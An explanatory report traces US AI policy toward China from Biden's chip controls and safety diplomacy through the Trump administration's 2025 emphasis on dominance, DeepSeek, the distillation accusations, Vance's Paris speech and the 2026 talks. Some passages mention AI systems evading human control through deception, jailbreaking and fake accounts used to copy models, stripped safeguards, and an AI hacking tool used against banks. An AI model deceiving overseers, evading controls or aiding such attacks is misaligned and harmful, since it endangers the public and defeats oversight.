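# The Trump administration's 2025 shift from safety to dominance in AI policy toward China, and the talks of 2026

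## US policy on AI and China before 2025

Since about 2022, US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has had two main concerns: the harm that advanced AI systems could do, and the chance that China could overtake the United States in building and using them. In public, officials under President Joe Biden usually emphasized the first. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, his officials emphasized the second and described AI as a race that the United States must win. Then, in 2026, the Trump administration opened talks with China about the dangers of AI. Because both concerns already shaped policy before 2025, the change that year was less clear-cut than the phrase "from safety to dominance" suggests.

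A safety framing treats AI policy mainly as a way to prevent harm from AI systems, including harms that rival countries share. A dominance framing treats it mainly as a contest in which the United States must stay ahead of China and set the world's standards. Either framing can justify the same measure. The US government might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon because such a weapon would threaten everybody, or because it wants foreign customers to trust American products. The difference is one of emphasis, since the Biden administration pursued both aims throughout.

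### The chip controls

The rivalry with China predates the 2025 shift in policy. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said in a speech on technology policy that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, according to the text the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022).

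Three weeks later the Commerce Department acted on it with new export controls, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers needed a licence to ship the most capable computing chips to China, or to ship parts for Chinese supercomputers. To keep Chinese factories from making such chips, Commerce also restricted manufacturing equipment and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese plants without a licence. These included plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. For Chinese-owned plants of this kind, the presumption was that Commerce would refuse a licence.

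Commerce justified the rules on military and human-rights grounds, saying China used these chips for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for surveillance of its own citizens. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Commerce officials connected the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the US lead in a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The administration updated the controls in October 2023, and Sullivan told reporters to expect more updates, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. The administration issued another round in December 2024.

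### Executive Order 14110, the AI Safety Institute and Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, a year after the first chip rules, Biden took his main action on AI risk by signing Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Several of its eight guiding principles (workers' rights, discrimination, privacy, consumer protection) had little to do with China or catastrophic risk.

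Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for testing these models, including by "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

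Biden then used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make developers tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) and the results of their red-team tests. Until Commerce set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Biden did not give Commerce the power to license a training run or forbid a release.

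Biden's order also reflected rivalry with other countries. He wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead", and he told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. The stated reason was foreign cyberattacks, and the provision fits a dominance framing about as well as a safety one. But he also committed the government to promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors", which is among the order's clearest statements of the safety framing.

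In the same week, Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would be part of NIST and do much of this work. It would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, evaluate the most advanced ones, and work with similar institutes in allied and partner countries, according to the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023). China was not among the intended partners. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

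Raimondo was in Britain when Commerce made the announcement, attending the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China also attended, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, offered more cooperation on governance in a speech there, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and that many AI risks are international by nature. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop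 their own national policies. The declaration set no limits on any model and created no inspections, so signing it committed Washington and Beijing to little.

### The Geneva talks

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The discussion took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and was the first official dialogue between the two governments on AI, and the only one of the Biden years. Radio Free Asia reported beforehand, in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, that nobody expected "deliverables".

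Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included Commerce officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

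Each government published its own account of the talks, and their complaints differed. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the United States reported raising "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) and called open lines of communication part of "responsibly managing competition". In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs in *China's readout*, China asked for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and took a "stern stance" against American restrictions.

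Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the same newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the failure to whom each side sent. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The delegation lists only partly support this, since a diplomat led the Chinese side but China also sent its science and industry ministries. The two sides also disagreed about substance. The deal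 most likely to interest Beijing was an exchange of chips for safety commitments, which Singer notes was rejected in 2024.

No second round took place, although Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to arrange one when they met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, according to the Chinese statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. On the same trip Sullivan defended the chip controls, while his government was negotiating new ones with the Netherlands and Japan, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024). The US election was ten weeks away. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

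That account is plausible, but Sullivan has a stake in it, and it leaves out the nearly five months between the Beijing agreement and Biden's departure. He also says that China's leaders felt considerably less urgency than the Americans did. Probably neither government wanted a second meeting enough to arrange one before the US administration changed.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden's AI diplomacy produced its most concrete result at his last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed that humans must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point.

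The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though people often describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It leaves each side free to use AI in early warning or targeting, for example, and includes no way to check compliance. Sullivan told reporters that neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to a machine, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

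Sullivan argues that the statement is important because it was hard to get. In his essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that it took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China visibly differed from Moscow by agreeing to it. China had also declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on military AI, according to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results of the whole dialogue modest and this one-sentence statement the most significant of them, which seems about right.

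Biden also pursued both aims at his meeting with Xi in Lima, where he said the United States would continue to keep advanced American technology from being used against its security.

### Safety and rivalry in the same policy

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on 24 October, is the best single piece of evidence that his policy mixed competition with safety. In it Biden warned that without fast and responsible action the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He ordered agencies to protect American AI from foreign spies to keep the country's lead, and to speed up the construction of computing facilities. He also gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) its most detailed instructions so far. Within 180 days it was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models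 before their release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they behaved harmfully when acting on their own.

Biden argued that testing was essential both to the benefits of AI and "to preserving United States AI leadership", which made safety work part of the case for staying ahead. Within days of the memorandum, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took it as proof that the administration was serious about the danger of losing a global AI race, in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024). In The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said he came into office with two premises, that China was determined to surpass the United States and that the two countries would have to find a way to live with each other regardless.

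The phrase "from safety to dominance" overstates the change in US policy. By 2022 the United States was already seeking a large lead over China and using chip controls to get it. In 2025 the government could still change how much weight it gave to safety and to dominance, and how officials justified their actions. It could keep both the tests and the chip controls while dropping the idea that Washington and Beijing face some of the same dangers. That would be a real change, because the idea of shared danger had brought China to Bletchley and both governments to Geneva.

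### What each kind of evidence can show

Speeches are good evidence of the message officials want an audience to hear, but weak evidence of what they will do. A speech about winning against China may also be meant for European regulators, or for opponents of regulation at home. Policy documents are stronger evidence when they give a named agency instructions and a deadline than when they only describe goals. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, made this point about Biden's National Security Strategy, calling it chiefly a signalling device and asking the White House to connect it to budgets. A government reveals its priorities when it reorganises an agency, because it has to decide where staff and money go. Tests of foreign models and decisions on chip sales are actions, and they are especially strong evidence when the government sacrifices something to take them or when they contradict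 its speeches. Talks show what a government is willing to do with a rival, though they can settle almost nothing, as in Geneva.

### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack.
- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.
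- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which calls for an AI action plan.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance speaks at the AI summit in Paris.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: Nvidia says the government will license sales of its H20 chip to China, which Washington had restricted in April.
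- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".
- 30 September 2025: CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek's models.
- 8 December 2025: Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump makes a state visit to China, where AI is on the agenda, as Fudan University (2026) recounts.
- 19 May 2026: Beijing confirms plans for a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.
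- 21 September 2026: News reports say that the two governments will seek a dialogue on AI, among them Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).
- 25 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and reach no binding AI agreement, but their governments will keep up the dialogue and discuss a way to report AI incidents, as Mills writes in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).
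- 10 November 2026: Secretary of State Marco Rubio says technical-level talks have taken place but there is nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

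## What US officials said about DeepSeek

One week into Trump's term, the Chinese startup DeepSeek gave his officials their first big occasion to talk about AI and China. On 20 January 2025, it had released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek said R1 performed as well as OpenAI's models, according to The Hill. The company became famous for the training cost of an earlier model, which it had said in December was just $5.6 million, Quartz reported. American companies were spending billions on AI at the time.

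Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more American chips, and DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese rival, put that in doubt. R1 was also an open-weight model, so customers could run it themselves instead of paying an American company for access. On Monday 27 January, a sell-off in technology shares took $1 trillion off US stocks, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other companies fell sharply, according to TechNode's *US investigates DeepSeek over national security concerns* (2025).

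### The first three days

Trump brought up DeepSeek that evening at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Miami. In a widely quoted line, he called the release a "wake-up call for our industries" and said they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". The official transcript is the White House's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025).

Just before that, he had welcomed the news, saying that a faster and cheaper way of making AI was "a positive" because American companies would do the same and get the same result for less money. He also wondered whether the reports were true, adding that "nobody really knows". He seems to have read the wake-up call remark from prepared text and improvised the welcome, but the transcript doesn't confirm this.

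Before discussing DeepSeek, Trump criticized Biden's "destructive" AI regulations, which he had revoked so that companies could focus on "being the best, not just being the most woken". He ended with a promise to "dominate the future like never before", which is the dominance framing, but he did not accuse China of anything in this passage. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a harder line on China, and Axios put the contrast in its headline, *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

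At her first briefing the next day, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the National Security Council was "looking into" what DeepSeek might mean for security, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). A reporter asked whether Trump saw anything suspicious in DeepSeek's origins or costs. Leavitt repeated the phrase "wake-up call", complained that the last administration "sat on their hands" while China developed its AI, and said Trump believed in "restoring American AI dominance", as The Tribune reported.

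David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the first of these officials to accuse DeepSeek of something specific. He told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that it had used distillation on OpenAI's models. In distillation, developers put a very large number of questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers, so that it learns to imitate the stronger model's reasoning. Sacks said the weaker model could "suck the knowledge" out of the stronger one, as quoted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*. The headline refers to the usual retort, that OpenAI had itself taken other people's work. When the interviewer asked about theft of intellectual property, Sacks said only that "it's possible", according to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*. Fortune (2025) noted that he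 gave no details of OpenAI's evidence.

Sacks also blamed the American companies, saying in the same interview that they had become "a little distracted" and perhaps "a little bit complacent" (quoted at more length in Li, 2025). This complaint was about their shrinking lead and would apply even if DeepSeek had copied nothing.

The harshest criticism came on 29 January from Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, at his Senate confirmation hearing. When Senator Deb Fischer asked how he would handle threats from the Chinese Communist Party in technology markets, Lutnick said he took "a very jaundiced view of China". He complained that DeepSeek relied on Meta's open platform and on the "tons" of Nvidia chips it had bought, according to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*. He said China could compete but should "stop using our tools to compete with us". He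 later told Senator Todd Young that DeepSeek had built its model "dirt cheap" with what it had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us".

In another answer he said, "They stole things, they broke in". He promised to enforce restrictions on China "because we must stay in the lead", as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025). He also argued that the United States should expect such theft until it backed its export controls with tariffs, according to The Washington Times (2025).

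Lutnick was mixing up very different things. Meta had published its models for others to build on, so using them was hardly theft. Whether buying Nvidia chips broke American rules depends on which chips DeepSeek bought and when. Breaking in would be a crime, but he gave no evidence in any of these answers that it had happened.

The officials made these remarks quickly, so the remarks mostly show which explanation they thought of first and are weak evidence about DeepSeek. Lutnick, who had not yet taken office, called the company a thief one day after Leavitt had said the security review was under way. It is more significant that Trump, Leavitt and Lutnick all talked about winning, dominance or staying in the lead, and that Sacks worried about the lead too. But much of this was aimed at other Americans. Trump used DeepSeek to argue for deregulation, Leavitt to criticise Biden, and Lutnick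 to argue for tariffs.

### The charge of copying

Sacks's claim about distillation has held up best of the accusations made that week, though few details became public for a year. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Those totals are for all three companies combined, so DeepSeek's share is unclear.

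OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, which is a reason for some caution about their claims. Distillation is also an ordinary technique in the industry. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects to its use for acquiring a rival's capabilities quickly and cheaply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told O'Brien that separating illicit distillation from normal requests would be like looking for needles in a haystack.

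The administration formally adopted the charge on 23 April 2026, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and "jailbreaking" (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes the memorandum. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios conceded that the copies do not fully match the originals but said they could appear to match them at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar reported that the State Department also sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the problem with foreign governments,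 and that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of the country's AI industry, O'Brien reports. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said China took intellectual property seriously.

Accusing the developer of distillation soon became a standard US response to a strong Chinese model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials said the company had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). That month Beijing accused American developers of training their models on the output of Chinese models, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic'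 theft from US rivals* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave the most detailed official account in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They named six Chinese companies and listed the American models that each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 against models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also said that the widely cited figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through malicious distillation.

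The dates weaken that last point. DeepSeek released its $5.6 million model in December 2024, so a campaign that began in late 2024 had little time to contribute to it. The campaign could more easily have helped with R1 and later models. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing told them to. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek and the other five companies did not respond to requests for comment, The Next Web reports.

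### Military use, data and censorship

Officials later began to link DeepSeek to China's military. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services. In a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited as evidence Chinese army procurement records that the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, had described the previous October. The committee acknowledged that when Nvidia was giving DeepSeek technical support, "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor".

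Procurement records are better evidence than anything the officials offered in January 2025. But a military purchase that involves a DeepSeek model does not prove that the company helped, because the Chinese army, like anyone else, can download an open-weight model.

Administration officials accused DeepSeek of aiding the Chinese military, but the administration held back from blacklisting it. In 2026 officials came close to adding the company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. According to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the White House stopped them to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi.

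Worries about data led to the first practical restriction. On 28 January 2025, the day of Leavitt's briefing, the US Navy warned its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing "potential security and ethical concerns", according to TechNode. The House Select Committee on China later gave a more specific reason, writing that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.

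Banning DeepSeek from government devices reduces that risk, which comes mainly from its app and website. People can run the open weights on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. In July 2026, dozens of American startups asked the administration to consider restricting only the government's own use of foreign models, The New Indian Express reports.

Running the model privately does not remove any censorship that DeepSeek trained into it. The committee also complained that DeepSeek manipulates its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda. Trump, Leavitt, Sacks and Lutnick did not mention censorship in the January remarks quoted above. In his April memorandum, Kratsios raised a related concern about copies of American models. He warned that copying could strip out guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China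 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Danger from the model itself

None of the January remarks addressed what people could do with a powerful model that anyone can download, which is where a safety framing would begin. Biden's order had covered this kind of problem, and Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out. At Lutnick's hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked what would replace the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick answered that Commerce could set technical standards, with "a light enough touch", and spoke of the need for "an American driven AI model in the world". He did not connect the question to DeepSeek, although he criticised the company in several other answers that day.

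Kratsios came closest to a safety argument in April 2026, when he wrote that distillation allows foreign actors to "strip security protocols" from the models they build, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic had made the same case in February, arguing that distilled models were unlikely to keep the guardrails of the originals and that foreign laboratories could feed such models into military and surveillance systems. The government's own institute had also tested DeepSeek's models by then. But Kratsios treated the danger as a result of Chinese copying, and he proposed helping American companies detect the copying and punishing those responsible. Neither he nor any other official quoted here described DeepSeek as a shared problem for Washington and Beijing.

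The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in November, warning in a joint report with the Select Committee that Chinese open-weight models were themselves becoming dangerous. An American developer had found that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

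The committees also described a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An attacker could use the same tool against a bank in Shanghai, so Beijing has its own reason to worry about it. The committees recommended building a competitive American alternative, finding out which Chinese models American companies are running, sharing threat information, deterring illicit copying and working with allies.

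## The Vice President's speech at the Paris summit

On 11 February 2025, two weeks after the fall in share prices, Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes to world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was his first major policy speech in office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Unlike the officials who reacted to DeepSeek in January, who were mostly answering questions at short notice, Vance had time to prepare, and he set AI safety aside more openly than any of them had. But he spent more than half of the speech on regulation, jobs and energy, and never mentioned China by name.

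Vance did not have to argue very hard against safety in Paris, because France had already moved the summit series away from it. The series had begun at Bletchley and continued in Seoul in May 2024, and Paris was the third summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted optimism and "action", meaning the adoption of AI, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that speakers on new security threats had to present their work in hotels around the city.

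Four days before the speech, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the White House had scrapped plans to send Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including staff of the AI Safety Institute. Vance led the delegation, which included Lynne Parker, principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sriram Krishnan, the office's senior adviser on AI. The delegation to the Bletchley summit had included the commerce secretary.

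Reuters relied on three unnamed people for the cancellations, and the institute did not immediately comment. If they were right, the cancellations are better evidence of a change than anything Vance said, because the administration gave up the chance to have the institute's staff in Paris. Chinese safety experts were there calling for cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, but the American officials best placed to answer them were absent. But the administration was three weeks old, and it may simply have been reluctant to let an institute it had inherited from Biden speak for it.

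### The four points

Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives the full transcript, 2,364 words long. After a joke about the free wine at Macron's dinner, Vance said that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the title of the Bletchley summit. Conferences on new technology were often "too risk averse", he thought, and AI called for the opposite attitude. He then announced four points:

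1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries and for businesses.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs.

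Vance's first point came closest to a dominance framing. He said that the United States led the world in AI and "plans to keep it that way", and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States and run on American chips. But he was speaking to potential customers, and he went on to offer them partnership. He wanted other countries to build on American technology, which would put the United States ahead of France as well as China.

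He was much more specific about regulation, and his examples were European. He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with legal costs, so that some blocked European users. He had heard that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". Neither law is chiefly about AI, and he did not mention the EU's AI Act, which had taken effect six months earlier.

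Vance said less about rules at home. He credited American success to an "open regulatory environment" and promised an AI action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The White House published the plan in July. He did not mention Biden or the order that Trump had revoked.

The most quoted line of Vance's speech came in a passage on energy. He had just complained that some friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. This was the only time he spoke of AI as something to be won, and he did not say from whom. In context, he was contrasting worry with building, and accusing America's friends of failing to build.

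### The argument about large companies

Vance's most substantial argument against safety rules was that those "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

He did not explain the mechanism, but it is a familiar one. Complying with a rule might take a team of lawyers. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford them, but the expense may keep a start-up out of the market. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule hurts its challengers more.

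In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI take the argument seriously but doubt that the administration does. They write that anyone worried about entrenched companies should ask whether a few of them ought to dominate AI at all, and should be willing to use competition law against them. Vance had once called for breaking up Google and had praised Lina Khan, the combative former head of the US competition regulator, but her successor under Trump was signalling a retreat from her policies.

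The argument works fairly well for the GDPR, which small firms have to obey too, but badly for the reporting duty in Biden's order, which applied mainly to models so large that only very well-funded developers could train them. A company's motive for wanting a rule is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show whether the rule would prevent harm. Not all the incumbents were asking for rules, either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Paris that week and told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times.

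### The sentence about safety at the end

Vance closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. If governments held themselves back on AI, he argued, they would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. This did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he added, "but focus matters", and the focus now should be on opportunity.

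Vance did not say which concerns would stay. Sanger (2025) remarked in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, written for the rest of the press, that Vance "spent no time" on guardrails against abuse. The qualification still deserves some weight, because it leaves room for the testing that the government later did. But his comparison of AI to a sword limits what the qualification can cover, because a sword is dangerous because of the person holding it. At Bletchley, the United States and China had agreed that AI could also cause catastrophic harm by accident, whoever controlled it, and Vance's speech does not address that possibility.

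### The passage on authoritarian regimes

In the middle of his third point, Vance moved from mocking American image generators that drew George Washington as a black man to accusing "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech. He said some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, capture foreign data and make propaganda.

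Vance said the administration would block all this, "full stop". It would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with allies to extend those protections, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He named no measures for doing so. This is still the firmest commitment in the speech that bears on China, and the administration's later decisions on chip exports can be judged against it.

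Vance ended the passage by warning the countries in the room against partnering with authoritarian regimes. He said they were all familiar with the cheap technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", that such regimes subsidised and exported. Partnering with one, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to infiltrate and seize the country's information infrastructure. He told them that if a deal looked too good to be true, they should remember the Silicon Valley saying that people who aren't paying for the product are the product.

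His listeners had little doubt that he meant China. Sanger counted "several warnings to China, without naming China", and Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, linked the remark about cheap technology to the free model DeepSeek had released the month before. The French analysis in Worldcrunch treats the warning as an answer to Macron, who had said the previous day that he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China. That seems right, as Vance was telling Europeans and others not to buy from China in this passage, rather than addressing Beijing.

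The evening before his speech, Vance left the official dinner at the Élysée Palace early. According to Worldcrunch, he left just before China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, took the floor. Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, citing The Telegraph, reports that he left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". A French journalist who was at the dinner thought Vance had heard the remarks as "pure anti-Trumpism". Vance gave no reason in either account, and he may just have been tired.

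### How much of the speech was about China

A count of the words in Roll Call's transcript gives a rough idea of what Vance most wanted to talk about.

| Subject | Words (approx.) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, jobs and training | 365 | 15% |
| Regulation in general or in the United States, including the argument about incumbents | 350 | 15% |
| European and other foreign rules, and European energy policy | 305 | 13% |
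| Energy, factories and the physical economy | 255 | 11% |
| Foreign adversaries | 230 | 10% |
| Ideological bias and free speech | 190 | 8% |
| American leadership, chips and partnership | 185 | 8% |
| Greetings, safety against opportunity, and the Lafayette story | 470 | 20% |

Vance gave about a tenth of the speech to foreign adversaries. He gave more to Europe and other foreign regulators, and nearly three times as much to regulation of all kinds. He mentioned "our European friends" and named the EU and two of its laws. Some sentences could go in more than one row, but moving them would not change these shares much.

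Vance kept his harshest words for the "authoritarian master", but China was not his main subject. Sanger, who was in the hall, reported that Vance cautioned "the Europeans in particular" that the United States planned to dominate AI, from the chips to the language models. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, described the speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords.

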